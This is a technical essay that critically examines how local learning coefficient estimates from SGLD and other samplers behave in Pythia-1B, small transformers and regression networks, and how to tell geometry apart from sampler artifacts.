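Shirodkar also compared these block estimates with a calculation that needs no sampling. It approximates the eigenvalues f of the block's Fisher information and sums ½·f/(f + 0.1) over them. This is the finite-scale formula for a quadratic loss, with 0.1 in place of γ/(nβ). Across the seven networks, the formula's rank correlation with the SGLD estimates was 0.82 for feed-forward blocks and 0.79 for attention blocks. The rank of the Fisher approximation, which ignores the eigenvalues' sizes, had a correlation of only 0.29. The values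 from SGLD and the formula often disagreed. For the network trained with plain SGD, the feed-forward estimate was 756 and the formula gave 65. Seven networks are few, but the comparison suggests that SGLD ranked these blocks largely by how many directions were steep enough to contribute at a finite scale.

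## What do short chains do in a pretrained language model?

The true learning coefficient of a pretrained language model is unknown, so estimates can't be compared with it. Researchers can still check whether a chain stays near the trained parameters and whether the loss affects where it goes. Ji and colleagues checked both on Pythia-1B, a language model with about a billion parameters and 154 published training checkpoints. At the settings of their main sweep, the chains moved far from the trained parameters, and the loss had little effect on their path.

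### The task and the chains

The task is to close nested brackets. The model reads a string of brackets, and the researchers score it only where the next token is a closing bracket, which must match the most recent unmatched opener. By the end of training, Pythia-1B ranks the correct closer first at 59.5% of these positions. The chains' loss was the cross-entropy at the same positions, with every other position counted as zero.

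Ji and colleagues ran the sweep at every checkpoint, on strings with two types of bracket and on strings with four. They estimated a coefficient for each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 feed-forward blocks), for each of its 16 layers and for the full model, which makes 49,588 estimates in all. When estimating a component's coefficient, they let only that component's weights move. Each estimate averages the loss over every update of two chains, including the early ones. The chains ran for 160 updates on a component, 180 on a layer and 210 on the full model.

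The inverse temperature nβ was 1.77 throughout. The localization γ increased from 0.012 for a head to 0.1 for the full model, while the step size decreased from 2.5×10⁻⁵ to 5×10⁻⁶. The researchers calibrated these values on heads at a single checkpoint and scaled them by hand for the larger parts.

### How far the weights move

A chain on one head covers a sampling time of 0.004, in which a free weight spreads by about 0.063. That sounds small, but the weights themselves are smaller. Over all components and checkpoints, the predicted spread has a median of 2.59 times the typical (root-mean-square) weight in the same matrix. Ji and colleagues also measured the displacement directly for five components and the full model at four checkpoints, which gives 24 conditions. The median endpoint was 4.76 times the typical weight. (The two medians differ partly because they cover different components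 and checkpoints.)

With noise of that size, the network did little better on average than guessing at random. At the final checkpoint, the full model's loss on closing brackets is 1.38 nats (units of natural logarithm), while the mean loss along the chain was 10.56. A model that gave the same probability to each of the 50,304 tokens in the vocabulary would have a loss of 10.83.

To see how much the loss affected this result, Ji and colleagues repeated the runs with the same noise but without the loss-gradient term. The full model's mean loss was 11.59, so the random walk alone raises the loss by 10.2 nats. Adding the gradient reduces that rise to 9.2 nats. The estimate therefore mostly reflects how much the loss rises under noise whose size the user chose.

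In a typical update, the gradient term was only about 10⁻⁵ times as long as the noise vector, but it still had an effect. This is probably because the noise is spread across a billion parameters, which makes it about 30,000 times smaller along any one direction than the whole noise vector. A gradient concentrated in a few sensitive directions can be comparable to the noise there, and it can keep pushing the same way from one step to the next.

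This chain has not converged, but running it longer would not bring it back near the trained network. The full-model estimate is about 5.5 when the closers' loss is spread over all positions, as in the sweep. The loss factor exp(−nβL) is therefore only about 240 times smaller at these ruined networks than at the trained one. In a billion dimensions, ruined networks outnumber working ones by far more than that. The localizing term would not help much, because at γ = 0.1 it allows each weight to spread by about 3, roughly a hundred times its typical size. So at these settings the localized posterior itself almost certainly puts most of its mass on ruined networks.

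### Colder chains and stronger localization

Ji and colleagues then reran the 24 conditions with γ = 100 and a much higher inverse temperature, using nβ = 636 (n/log n for the 5,475 scored positions) and nβ = 1,700. They describe these as the reference library's settings, though DevInterp's quick-start example uses nβ = 30.

They also counted a displaced network as local only if it preserved the checkpoint's predictions and no weight tensor moved by more than half its typical size. Predictions counted as preserved if their KL divergence from the checkpoint's was at most 0.02 nats, the loss changed by at most 0.1 nats and the accuracy changed by at most two percentage points. The table gives the median displacements over the 24 conditions and the full model's mean loss at the final checkpoint, where the unperturbed loss is 1.38.

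| Settings | γ | Displacement / typical weight | Chains that end with predictions preserved | Mean loss, full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main sweep, nβ = 1.77 | 0.012 to 0.1 | 4.76 | 0 of 48 | 10.56 |
| nβ = 636, η = 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 0.81 |
| nβ = 636, η = 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 3.42 |
| nβ = 1,700, η = 10⁻⁵ | 100 | 2.96 | 0 of 48 | 1.12 |
| nβ = 1,700, η = 10⁻⁴ | 100 | 6.88 | 0 of 48 | 7.24 |
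| Strong localization, η = 10⁻⁷ | 10⁶ | 0.08 | 48 of 48 | 1.41 |

The displacement is the same at both inverse temperatures, so the loss still has no visible effect on how far the chain moves. The diffusion formula from earlier sections, which leaves out the loss, confirms this. It gives a spread per weight of √((1 − exp(−γηT))/γ), which is 0.038 for the smaller step size and 0.089 for the larger. Their ratio is 2.32, the same as the ratio of the measured displacements.

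The loss does affect the chain's direction, which makes the problem worse here. In both runs with the smaller step size, η = 10⁻⁵, the full model's loss fell below its starting value. The usual estimate was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions, depending on the settings. Its median at η = 10⁻⁵ was −172 for nβ = 636 and −544 for nβ = 1,700. At η = 10⁻⁴, the chains on the full model and the feed-forward blocks diverged.

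The negative values arise because the checkpoint is not a minimum of the bracket loss. Pythia learned to continue general text, and at 31% of the scored positions its top prediction is an opening bracket, which is usually also a legal continuation. The chain's loss includes only positions where a closing bracket comes next, so a chain can lower it just by making closing brackets more likely everywhere. As the formula for a slope showed, the downhill drift lowers the estimate in proportion to (nβ)², while curvature at first raises it only in proportion to nβ. Raising nβ from 1.77 to 636 therefore increases the slope's effect relative to the curvature's by a factor of about 360.

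A strong enough localizing term does keep the chain in place. Ji and colleagues calculate that limiting the weights' movement to 0.05 times their typical size takes a γ of about 7×10⁵, which is seven orders of magnitude above the sweep's values. By the formula for a quadratic loss, a direction reaches half of its full contribution only if its curvature is at least γ/(nβ), or about 1,100 at nβ = 636 and 400,000 at nβ = 1.77. Such a chain reaches equilibrium within its 160 updates, but the Gaussian penalty almost entirely determines the distribution it samples.

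They conclude that tuning the chain cannot keep it local, and that the user has to restrict the draws to the region. Their runs support this for the inverse temperatures they tried. Raising nβ together with γ would in principle restore the influence of the loss, but it would require even smaller steps and, with this loss, would also amplify the slope.

### What the estimates follow over training

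If a chain always ends up at weights where the network no longer works, the average loss along it is roughly the same at every checkpoint. The estimate is nβ times the difference between that constant and the checkpoint's loss, so it rises during training only because the checkpoint's loss falls. This describes the full-model estimates quite well. Across the 154 checkpoints, their correlation with the negative of the unperturbed loss is 0.989 for two bracket types and 0.991 for four.

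Ji and colleagues tested the explanation by fitting a single constant for the average loss along the chain. This constant accounts for 86% of the variance in the estimates for two bracket types and 92% for four. When they instead set it to the loss of a uniform guess, it accounts for 60% for four types and does worse than a flat line for two. Most of the agreement comes from the large fall in loss early in training. From step 2,000 onwards, the fitted constant accounts for only 18% of the variance for two types and 49% for four, so the later estimates also reflect something else.

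The estimates for single components are harder to dismiss. Ji and colleagues compared them with a linear probe that uses activations in an early layer to predict how far back the most recent unmatched opener is. The model learns this quantity during training. Across checkpoints, the median rank correlation with the probe's accuracy is 0.75 for a component's estimate and 0.15 for the effect of deleting the component's output (zero-ablation). When the steady trend over training is removed, the correlations are 0.60 and 0.02.

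The correlation stays at about 0.60 after also controlling for the unperturbed loss, so the explanation that fits the full model doesn't account for it. Weight size explains part of the correlation, because the chain adds noise of a fixed absolute size, which does more harm where weights are small. Also controlling for weight size lowers the correlation to 0.46 for four bracket types and 0.24 for two.

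Between adjacent checkpoints, however, changes in the estimate and changes in the probe have a median correlation of only 0.05. This suggests that the two share a slow trend but don't move together from one checkpoint to the next. It is weak evidence against the estimates in particular, because the alternatives (the Fisher information, the gradient norm and zero-ablation) did about as poorly on the same test, scoring between −0.03 and 0.06.

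The ranking of components within a checkpoint is very stable. The loss was still rising along most chains when they stopped, but the ranking from the last 60 updates has a median correlation of 0.994 with the ranking from all updates. At the 12 checkpoints where Ji and colleagues also had estimates for brackets in natural text, the rankings from the two kinds of input had a median correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.35 for rankings by zero-ablation.

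The choice of averaging window hardly affects the order, but this stability doesn't show that the order reflects the localized posterior. Both averages come from the same chains, and a component that is fragile under random noise will look fragile in either window.

### Sampling that leaves the model intact

Ji and colleagues also built a measurement that avoids these problems. They used the KL divergence from the checkpoint's own predictions as the loss. This divergence is zero at the checkpoint and never negative, so the chain starts at an exact minimum and has no slope to drift down. They measured each displacement in units of the typical weight in its tensor. They sampled with a Metropolis method, which proposes a move and accepts or rejects it according to the change in loss. Unlike SGLD, this method has no error from finite step size or minibatches.

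For the final checkpoint, they set nβ = 1,000 and γ = 100 in the new units, so the penalty alone limits each weight's movement to about a tenth of the weight's typical size. They ran four chains for every component, on synthetic bracket strings and on natural text containing brackets. All 288 estimates passed strict convergence tests, which required a Gelman–Rubin statistic below 1.01 and chains equivalent to at least 400 independent draws.

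In these runs, the Gaussian penalty kept the chains local, with no hard boundary. The researchers used the explicit region that preserves predictions in a separate measurement across training. For that measurement, they drew displacements directly from the Gaussian, discarded any that left the region, and weighted the rest by exp(−nβ·loss).

The Metropolis estimates rank the components almost exactly as the trace of the Fisher information does, with a correlation of 0.997 on the bracket strings. The trace is the sum of the curvatures h over all directions. When nβh is far below γ in every direction, the quadratic formula reduces to nβ/(2γ) times the trace, which explains the match.

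An estimate of λ should not depend on nβ or γ, at least once nβ is large. Ji and colleagues varied both settings for 18 components. Doubling nβ multiplied the median estimate by 1.95, and halving it multiplied the estimate by 0.51. Doubling the radius of the Gaussian, which divides γ by four, multiplied the estimate by 3.86. The estimate is nearly proportional to nβ/γ, so its size mostly reflects the settings, and the information about the network is in the factor multiplying nβ/γ.

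The sampler's moves support the same conclusion. Each proposal keeps only 44% of the current displacement and replaces the rest with fresh noise. Moves that large work in two million dimensions for a head, or 34 million for a feed-forward block, only if the loss barely restricts the draws.

Getting closer to λ requires raising nβ until the loss restricts the sampler's movement. Ji and colleagues tried this for seven components at six checkpoints, with inverse temperatures up to a million and a sampler that also uses gradients. They ran each case with both the actual loss and its quadratic approximation. Of the 630 pairs of runs, 405 passed the convergence tests. The failures were mostly at nβ of 100,000 or more, where the stiffest directions force small steps and the others relax slowly, and in feed-forward blocks with the widest Gaussian. At the two narrower radii and nβ up to 10,000, where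 the runs converged, the estimate was still proportional to nβ. Replacing SGLD with this sampler therefore removes SGLD's bias but not the slow relaxation.

### A count with no plateau

A quadratic loss requires no sampling, because the formula uses only the eigenvalues of the Fisher information. Ji and colleagues approximated these eigenvalues for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints. They could then calculate a perfect sampler's result at inverse temperatures where no chain would work.

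The table shows how the estimate grows at the final checkpoint. The middle column gives the median ratio, across components, of the estimate to the value it would have if it kept growing in proportion to nβ/γ. The last column applies these medians to a head with a Fisher trace of 0.1, which is typical for this model.

| nβ/γ | Relative to proportional growth | Implied estimate for one head |
|---|---|---|
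| 10² | 0.87 | 4 |
| 10³ | 0.58 | 29 |
| 10⁴ | 0.28 | 140 |
| 10⁵ | 0.11 | 540 |
| 10⁶ | 0.04 | 2,150 |

The same head has an estimate of about 0.5 at the settings of the Metropolis runs, where nβ/γ is 10. For comparison, half its parameter count is about a million.

The estimate in this table keeps changing with nβ/γ, whereas an estimate of λ would plateau over some range. At the bottom of the table, the table's estimate still grows fourfold with each tenfold increase in nβ/γ. Beyond the table, the growth per tenfold increase rises to factors of 6.7 and 8.4, as the very small eigenvalues that make up most of the spectrum begin to contribute. No gap in the eigenvalues separates constrained directions from free ones, so at every setting the estimate counts the directions stiffer than a threshold the user chooses.

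The measurement also captures almost none of what makes λ differ from a count of curved directions. Ji and colleagues calculated that, within the region that preserves predictions, the non-quadratic part of the loss adds a median of 0.03% to the estimate at nβ/γ = 10⁴. A quartic direction, which should contribute 1/4 to λ, is almost undetectable at this scale.

The remaining signal is still a reproducible property of the network. On a fresh set of bracket strings, the Fisher traces of 33 components followed nearly the same course over training as on the original set, with a rank correlation of 0.997. Sampling the eight first-layer heads jointly with the Metropolis method gave an estimate of 3.90, 5.8% below the sum of their separate estimates. Under a quadratic loss, the joint estimate must fall below the sum whenever several heads constrain the same directions.

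The Metropolis estimates also correlate with the effect of zero-ablating the components. The rank correlation is 0.64 on bracket strings and 0.16 on natural text. These correlations rose to 0.86 and 0.56 when Ji and colleagues gave every weight the same absolute spread instead of one scaled to its tensor, although such a rescaling would not change the learning coefficient itself.

In the SGLD sweep, a component's estimate has almost no association with its Fisher trace over training (−0.07 after controlling for the loss, weight size and training step). Its association with a coefficient for how the loss departs from its quadratic approximation is 0.50. This is expected because a chain that travels several times the size of a typical weight is far outside the range where curvature at the starting point predicts the loss.

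### How typical are these chains?

The study covers one model and one synthetic task, and most of its sweep is unconverged by the standard of Lau and colleagues, who advise running a chain until its loss stops rising. But short runs are common at this scale. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025) estimated the coefficient for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, using four chains of 200 steps for the smaller models and 100 steps from one billion parameters upwards. Computing time is an obvious reason, since a single estimate for the largest model took about three and a half hours on an H200, a high-end GPU.

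The other settings differ a great deal. For Pythia-1B, Urdshals and colleagues used γ = 300, nβ = 30 and a step size of 3×10⁻⁵. They used next-token loss on the Pile, Pythia's training data, so their checkpoints were probably much closer to a minimum of that loss than to a minimum of the bracket-matching loss. They also preconditioned the chains with RMSProp-style step sizes, which the bracket study did not do. Hitchcock and Hoogland found this more reliable than plain SGLD in large networks with known coefficients.

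These differences may not keep the weights close to where they started. Without preconditioning, a free weight would spread by about 0.044 at the settings of Urdshals and colleagues, compared with 0.063 for a head in the bracket sweep. Preconditioning could make the real figure quite different.

*Patterning* (2026) uses the same nβ and γ for language models, with 300 draws and a step size of 3×10⁻⁴. At one step per draw and without preconditioning, the chain is long enough for the localizing term to take full effect, which would limit a free weight's typical displacement to about 0.058. For a small network that balances parentheses, the paper uses γ = 500 and 5,000 draws, because larger steps tended to make the sampling unstable. Published values of γ span several orders of magnitude. An earlier DevInterp release page lists as a known issue that estimating the coefficient is "currently more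 of an art than a science".

There is some evidence that the chains run by Urdshals and colleagues measured more than noise damage. They compressed each checkpoint by rounding its weights to a limited number of values, and recorded how many values were needed to keep the rise in loss below 0.5. Over a large range of checkpoints, this number rose linearly with the estimated coefficient (R² of at least 0.98). They treat this as an independent check on the estimates, but concede that the estimates are sensitive to the settings and probably differ from the true coefficients.

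The linear fit is less conclusive than its R² suggests. In most of the models, the estimate and the number of values both rise steadily during training. The estimate would rise steadily even if the chain ruined the network, because it is based on the gap between the chain's loss and the checkpoint's loss, and the checkpoint's loss falls during training. The fits also leave out some of the checkpoints.

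In a more informative experiment, Urdshals and colleagues added Gaussian noise directly to the weights and recorded how much each checkpoint could tolerate. When the noise was proportional to each weight, the tolerated amount mostly fell as the estimated coefficient rose. When the noise was the same size for every weight, the relationship was more complicated, which they attribute to changes in the size of the weights during training. If the estimate only measured the damage from equal noise on every weight, it should have closely tracked the tolerance to that noise. Because preconditioned chains do not add equal noise, this is only modest evidence that the loss gradient mattered in their runs. Repeating those runs without the gradient would be a much stronger test.

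## Why might estimates from unconverged chains still carry information?

The usual defence of short chains is that most uses don't need the exact value of λ. If every chain runs with the same settings, the errors may be about the same at every checkpoint, so a rise or fall in the estimate would still reflect a rise or fall in λ. Another defence is that the chain measures a simpler version of the learning problem, without the finest patterns in the data. One can also give up λ as the target and treat a finite-temperature average as worth knowing in itself.

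### Stages of training in small transformers

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, followed two networks through training. One was a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned to fit linear regressions from examples in its input. The researchers divided each run into five stages at the plateaus of the estimated local learning coefficient, then looked for matching changes in the network. In the language model, the first four stages ended at 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000 steps. Over these stages the model learned, in order, common pairs of tokens, longer common sequences, and the two halves of an induction circuit, a set of attention heads that continues a sequence seen earlier in the input. The researchers found no significant change to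 match the last stage of either network.

They kept the sampler settings fixed and reset the random seed at each checkpoint, so every chain received the same noise and the same batches. Reusing the seed smooths the curve without changing its overall shape. They chose the settings by sweeping step size, nβ and γ on a grid at the final checkpoint of the regression network. They then checked the chosen settings at some earlier checkpoints, because settings that work late in training can make chains diverge earlier. A sweep at one checkpoint shows how the value depends on the settings, but not whether the plateaus would stay in the same places if the settings changed.

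Whether these chains had time to converge depends largely on γ. The localizing term takes about 2/(ηγ) steps to act on a flat direction, and the table compares this number with the run length. The comparison does not account for the preconditioning that Urdshals and colleagues used. For the language model, it uses γ = 100 from the appendix text, although an appendix table gives 200.

| Runs | nβ | γ | Steps for the localizing term to act | Steps run |
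|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoogland and colleagues, language model | 22 | 100 | 20 | 200 |
| Hoogland and colleagues, regression | 67 | 67 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Carroll and colleagues, regression | 30 | 0.01 | 4 million | 4,000 |
| Urdshals and colleagues, 14 million parameters | 30 | 300 | 7 | 200 |
| Urdshals and colleagues, 6.9 billion parameters | 30 | 300 | 2,200 | 100 |

On a quadratic loss, the chains in the first two rows would both reach equilibrium, so their main error would come from the finite scale rather than the length of the run. A direction contributes half its full value when its curvature is γ/(nβ), which is about 4.6 for the language model and 1 for the regression network. Directions with much lower curvature contribute very little.

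A change in the loss alone could nearly produce the full Pythia-1B model's curve, but it can't explain the regression network's. Between steps 40,000 and 320,000, the regression network's estimate fell markedly while its predictions on typical inputs kept improving. That improvement would have raised the estimate if the loss along the chain had stayed constant.

A change in curvature is harder to rule out. During the same period, many weights in the network's final normalization layer went to zero. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that this partly explains the fall, since the outputs stop depending on many other parameters. λ may really have dropped, but the estimate would start falling long before any weight reached zero. If a normalization weight g, held fixed, multiplies another parameter and gives it a curvature of 10g², then at these settings that parameter contributes 0.45 to the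 estimate when g = 1 and 0.05 when g = 0.1. Its contribution to λ is 1/2 in both cases and vanishes only when g is exactly zero.

Hoogland and colleagues compared the estimate with two measures of curvature, the trace and the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian. From about step 20,000 the curvature fell while the estimate was still rising, and from about step 120,000 it rose while the estimate was falling. So the estimate isn't just the trace multiplied by sampler settings. It could still be a count of the directions above some curvature, since such a count can fall while the trace rises. For example, if ten directions have curvature 1 and one has curvature 100, the trace is 110 and the estimate at γ/(nβ) = 1 is 3.0. If the ten fall to 0.1 and the one rises to 200, the trace rises to 201 and the estimate falls to 0.95, while λ stays at 5.5.

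The match between stages and learned structure is suggestive. The first four stages appeared in all five training runs of the language model, and five runs of the regression network were nearly alike. However, the researchers searched for structural changes after finding the stages, and a language model is nearly always learning something. A stricter test would include training runs in which no new circuit forms, to see whether the estimate stays level.

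### Differences between attention heads

In *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024) estimated the coefficient for each attention head in the same language model, letting only that head's weights move during sampling. They sorted the 16 heads into types without using the estimates, mainly by removing each head and checking which predictions got worse. When they clustered the heads by the shape of their estimate curves over training, the clusters matched these types. In the second layer, heads with higher estimates had also memorized more token combinations.

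Wang and colleagues' best evidence comes from changing the data instead of the checkpoint. At the end of training, the model's two induction heads had nearly identical estimates on general text, but on computer code one head's estimate was significantly higher. They predicted that this head had specialized in patterns common in code, and the predictions that worsened most without it did involve more punctuation and syntax.

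Weight scale can't easily explain this result, since each head's weights are the same for both kinds of text. Curvature can, because a head that matters more for code has a more sharply curved loss on code. That is still useful to know, but it concerns the head's importance rather than its degeneracy. Changing the data also leaves the checkpoint further from a minimum, because the model was trained on general text. The resulting slope lowers the estimate, possibly by different amounts for the two heads.

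Wang and colleagues don't claim that the values are accurate, but they believe that the order of the heads is right. In deep linear networks, the estimates were in the right order even where the values were wrong, though those networks differed greatly in size. For heads of equal size, it is easy to construct an example where the order is wrong. Suppose one head has 100 directions of curvature 100 and another has 300 directions of curvature 0.5, with all other directions flat. The true coefficients are 50 and 150. With nβ = 22 and γ = 100, even a perfect sampler would return about 48 and 15, which reverses the order.

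As a check, Wang and colleagues measured curvature directly. The Hessian trace partly separated the types of head in the first layer, but it was noisier than the estimate and missed one of the stage boundaries. They also counted the Hessian eigenvalues above a threshold. The largest eigenvalue reached about 5,000 during training, and they chose a threshold of 500 somewhat arbitrarily because the spectrum had no gap. The count barely changed early in training. But at the settings Hoogland and colleagues used for this model, directions with curvatures of about 5 and above would contribute to a chain's estimate. The count excludes those between 5 and 500, so the comparison doesn't show that the estimate measures more than curvature.

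An eigenvalue of 5,000 is also a problem because, at those settings, a chain on a quadratic loss diverges if any curvature exceeds about 180. The published estimates were stable, so at checkpoints with such steep directions the chains must have left the region where the quadratic approximation holds. The formulas for step-size bias don't apply there, and we can't assume the bias was the same at other checkpoints.

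### Simpler and more complex solutions

Carroll and colleagues used estimates to explain why a network changes strategy. They trained each transformer on regression problems built from either a fixed set of M tasks (M ranged from 1 to 32,768) or an unlimited supply. For intermediate values of M, the network first behaved like ridge regression, a general method that also works on new tasks. Later it moved towards a solution that memorizes the M tasks and is more accurate on them but worse on others.

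Carroll and colleagues draw their explanation from Watanabe's theory of Bayesian learning, in which a learner with n examples favors the solution with the lower nL + λ·log n. This can be the simpler solution when n is small, but it is the more accurate one once n is large enough. They present the estimated coefficients of the two solutions as support for this account.

Ranking the two solutions' learning coefficients correctly is enough to show a trade-off between loss and complexity, but not to predict the number of examples at which the posterior switches from one solution to the other. Suppose the memorizing solution has a loss 0.01 lower and a coefficient 20 higher. The posterior then favors it above about 20,000 examples. If both estimates were half their true values, the predicted switch would be at about 9,000. The chains were also too short for shallow directions to relax, so a solution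 with more steep directions would have a higher estimate even if the two true coefficients were equal.

### Compressibility in Pythia models

The linear relationship that Urdshals and colleagues found in Pythia models is among the few checks at the scale of billions of parameters. They also give a theoretical reason to expect it. Suppose that rounding each of a model's d weights to a grid may raise the loss by at most ε. They argue that a cell of the grid should then have no more volume than V(ε), which, ignoring constants and logarithmic corrections, gives

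bits per weight = (λ/d) · log₂(1/ε).

This formula doesn't explain their data. It makes the number of bits linear in λ, but they fitted a line to the number of rounding values, which grows exponentially with the number of bits. The formula also predicts far too few bits. At their tolerance of ε = 0.5, it gives λ/d bits per weight. Their estimates of λ are in the hundreds, for models with millions to billions of parameters, so the prediction is less than a thousandth of a bit, while rounding to just two values takes one bit. The correlation is therefore an empirical finding that still needs an explanation.

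The sampling settings are the same for all checkpoints of a model but differ between models. The step size falls from 10⁻³ for the smallest model to 3×10⁻⁶ for the largest, so comparisons between models would reflect differences in sampling time as well as geometry. The paper compares only checkpoints of a single model, on the stated hypothesis that temperature doesn't confound such comparisons.

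Even within a single model, the estimate and the number of rounding values both mostly rise with training time. Plots of the number of rounding values against the training step looked much the same as plots against the estimate.

The very close fit between the estimate and compressibility is specific to one method of compression. Urdshals and colleagues also compressed the models by approximating weight matrices with ones of lower rank. Measured this way, the compressibility of the 6.9-billion-parameter model seemed to level off late in training, although the estimate kept rising. The linear fits were also worse when they set the rounding range by the largest weight instead of choosing the range that minimized the loss.

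Weight scale is a less likely explanation for the quantization result. Because the rounding range adapts to each checkpoint, multiplying all the weights by a constant would not change the number of values needed, as long as the network's outputs stayed the same. The same rescaling would generally change an estimate made at fixed γ.

### Does the chain measure a coarser problem?

The theory defines λ only at a minimum, and most checkpoints aren't minima. *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients* (Chen and Murfet, 2025) suggests that estimates at these checkpoints may look sensible because the chain responds only to the coarser patterns in the data. A checkpoint could be close to a minimum of the loss on those patterns even if it is not a minimum of the full loss.

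They treat text as a table of the probability of each continuation given each context. A singular value decomposition splits this table into "modes", patterns ordered by strength. In the Pile, for instance, one strong mode links contexts such as "in response" and "in order" to the next token "to". Dropping the weaker modes leaves a coarser distribution with its own loss, L′.

Their theorem compares a chain on L with a chain on L′. Both start at the same point, use the same settings and receive the same injected noise. In a region that contains both chains, the theorem assumes that:

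- the gradients of L and L′ differ by less than A;
- the two losses themselves differ by less than B;
- the gradient of the minibatch loss changes by at most M times the distance moved, and the loss L_n by at most Q times that distance;
- nβM lies between γ − 2/η and γ.

For a constant step size, and with enough data and large enough minibatches, the two estimates then differ with high probability by less than

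nβ·Q·A / (γ/(nβ) − M) + 2nβ·B,

up to terms that can be made arbitrarily small. The proof follows the distance between the chains. At each step the difference in gradients can push them apart by at most η·nβ·A/2, while the localizing term pulls them together faster than the curvature of the loss can separate them. The distance therefore never exceeds A/(γ/(nβ) − M).

For Pythia-6.9B with nβ = 10 and γ = 300, Chen and Murfet argue that Q is probably below 10. If Q were 10 and M were 20, the bound would be 10A + 20B, so gradients that differ by 0.1 and losses that differ by 0.05 would change the estimate by at most 2. Chen and Murfet don't measure A or B, but argue that both are plausibly small because a network that hasn't yet learned a coarse distinction gets little gradient from finer ones.

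The condition nβM < γ is the main difficulty. At these settings it requires M to be below 30, but M must be at least as large as the steepest curvature in the region. Chen and Murfet cite a value of 150 for a small image network and could not find a value for a large transformer. Wang and colleagues found an eigenvalue of about 5,000 in a much smaller transformer, which suggests that the condition can fail by a wide margin.

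Meeting the condition also makes nβh less than γ in every direction. By the quadratic formula, each direction then contributes less than 1/4 instead of the full 1/2. On a quadratic loss, the theorem therefore covers only settings where a perfect sampler would return less than half of λ.

Agreement between the two chains also does not mean that either has reached equilibrium. They start at the same point and receive the same noise, so they agree at first because neither has moved far. One of the step sizes that Chen and Murfet list is 10⁻⁵, with 100 steps per chain. At those settings, the accumulated pull of the localizing term is only 0.15, so the flat directions remain far from equilibrium, but the bound still applies.

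The theorem holds for any two losses that satisfy its assumptions, even if they have nothing to do with modes. It shows that the estimate can't distinguish L from L′, but not that the estimate equals the learning coefficient of L′ or that the checkpoint is a minimum of L′. Chen and Murfet say they have not completely resolved the last point, and they call the need for large minibatches a weakness of their treatment.

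At least some of the sensible estimates away from minima can be explained more simply by settings that keep the gradient's contribution small. On a pure slope with gradient g, the equilibrium value is −(nβ)²‖g‖²/γ, which is only −4.7‖g‖² at the settings for the small language model. With the same γ and an nβ of 72,000, it would be about −50 million times ‖g‖². Hoogland and colleagues report stable estimates throughout training provided that the localization is strong enough, and the formula predicts this without any coarser loss.

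### Readings at a finite temperature

Chen and Murfet describe the inverse temperature as setting the resolution of the measurement. Their bound loosens as nβ rises, so keeping it tight requires a finer L′ with more modes. Similarly, in the quadratic formula, a parameter that affects predictions only after one rare phrase has curvature proportional to the phrase's frequency, so it contributes little until nβ is large. At low nβ, the estimate therefore mostly reflects common patterns, which may be what a user wants.

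If the chain has converged, its average also has an exact meaning at any temperature. Define the local free energy as

F(nβ) = −log ∫ exp(−nβ·[L_n(w) − L_n(w*)] − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²) dw.

Differentiating F with respect to nβ gives the mean excess loss, so the finite-scale average equals nβ·dF/d(nβ), the slope of F against log(nβ). In Bayesian terms, F is the penalty for a solution's complexity, apart from its loss at w* and a constant set by γ. The finite-scale average measures how fast this penalty grows with the logarithm of the effective sample size nβ, and λ is the limiting rate.

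For a quadratic loss, the free energy F is ½·Σ log(1 + nβh_i/γ) plus a constant, so it depends on the steepness of the directions as well as their number. A steeper solution therefore gives a Bayesian learner a higher free energy at a finite sample size, even if λ is the same. This helps the argument of Carroll and colleagues, because the curvature that contaminates an estimate of λ belongs in the trade-off they describe. But a single estimate at nβ = 30 gives only the slope of F at that point, and F is the sum of such slopes over a range of nβ.

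Near a quadratic minimum, an unconverged chain still measures how quickly the loss rises within a distance of about √(ηT) in each direction. This can be a useful measure of robustness, though it depends on the units of the weights. This interpretation fails if the chain is on a slope or the steps are too large. Chen and Murfet note that physicists have long known that Langevin dynamics with a finite step samples a modified distribution, and suggest that the physicists' correction methods might make estimates more accurate.

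### What fixed settings guarantee

If the settings, batches and noise are the same, the chain's path depends only on the network and its loss. A difference between the estimates at two checkpoints must then come from a difference between the networks. Any error that is the same at both checkpoints cancels. But most of the errors in these estimates depend on curvature, so they may not cancel. Wang and colleagues report that the Hessian's eigenvalues changed significantly during training.

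For a quadratic loss at equilibrium, the estimate depends on each curvature h only through nβh/γ. If every curvature rises tenfold during training, the estimate changes exactly as if the user had raised nβ tenfold, although λ stays the same. In the calculations for Pythia-1B, a tenfold increase in nβ/γ multiplied the estimate by roughly four to seven over most of the range. Weight growth can instead lower the estimate. If a normalization step cancels the overall scale of a layer's weights, doubling them leaves the outputs unchanged but divides the layer's curvature by four.

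The bias therefore cancels best between checkpoints with similar curvature, and comparisons between early and late training are the least reliable. In the small language model, Hessian eigenvalues were smaller early in training, so the increase in curvature could have raised the estimate even if λ had stayed constant.

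## How can geometry be told apart from sampler dynamics in a given estimate?

Changing the sampler settings one at a time shows what an estimate depends on, because an exponent, a count of stiff directions and the spread of a random walk respond differently to the same change. Keeping the settings fixed does not make the errors cancel. Each of the six tests below takes only a few extra runs. Their order matters because a step that is too large or a run that is too short makes the later tests hard to interpret.

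An invented network will serve as the example. It has 100,000 parameters, measured in units of a typical weight. Its loss is exactly quadratic, with curvature 1 in 60 directions, 0.01 in 200 and 0.0001 in 1,000, and it is flat in all the others. Each curved direction adds 1/2, so λ = 630. The user doesn't know this and starts a chain at the minimum with nβ = 1,000, γ = 1, η = 4×10⁻⁴, batches of 1,000 and 250 steps. The estimate is 102.2. (All the figures for this network are expected values at the last step, from the quadratic formulas given earlier, with per-example gradient variance equal to curvature.)

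### Step size and run length

**Halving η and doubling the number of steps** keeps the sampling time at 0.1, so any change in the estimate comes from step-size or minibatch error. Here the estimate falls to 98.6. Both errors are roughly proportional to η, so a straight line through the estimates at the two step sizes gives 95.0 at η = 0, close to the exact 95.4. Doubling the batch size at the original step size gives 100.5, so minibatch noise accounts for about half of the excess. If halving η changes nothing, the step is small enough, but the run may still be too short.

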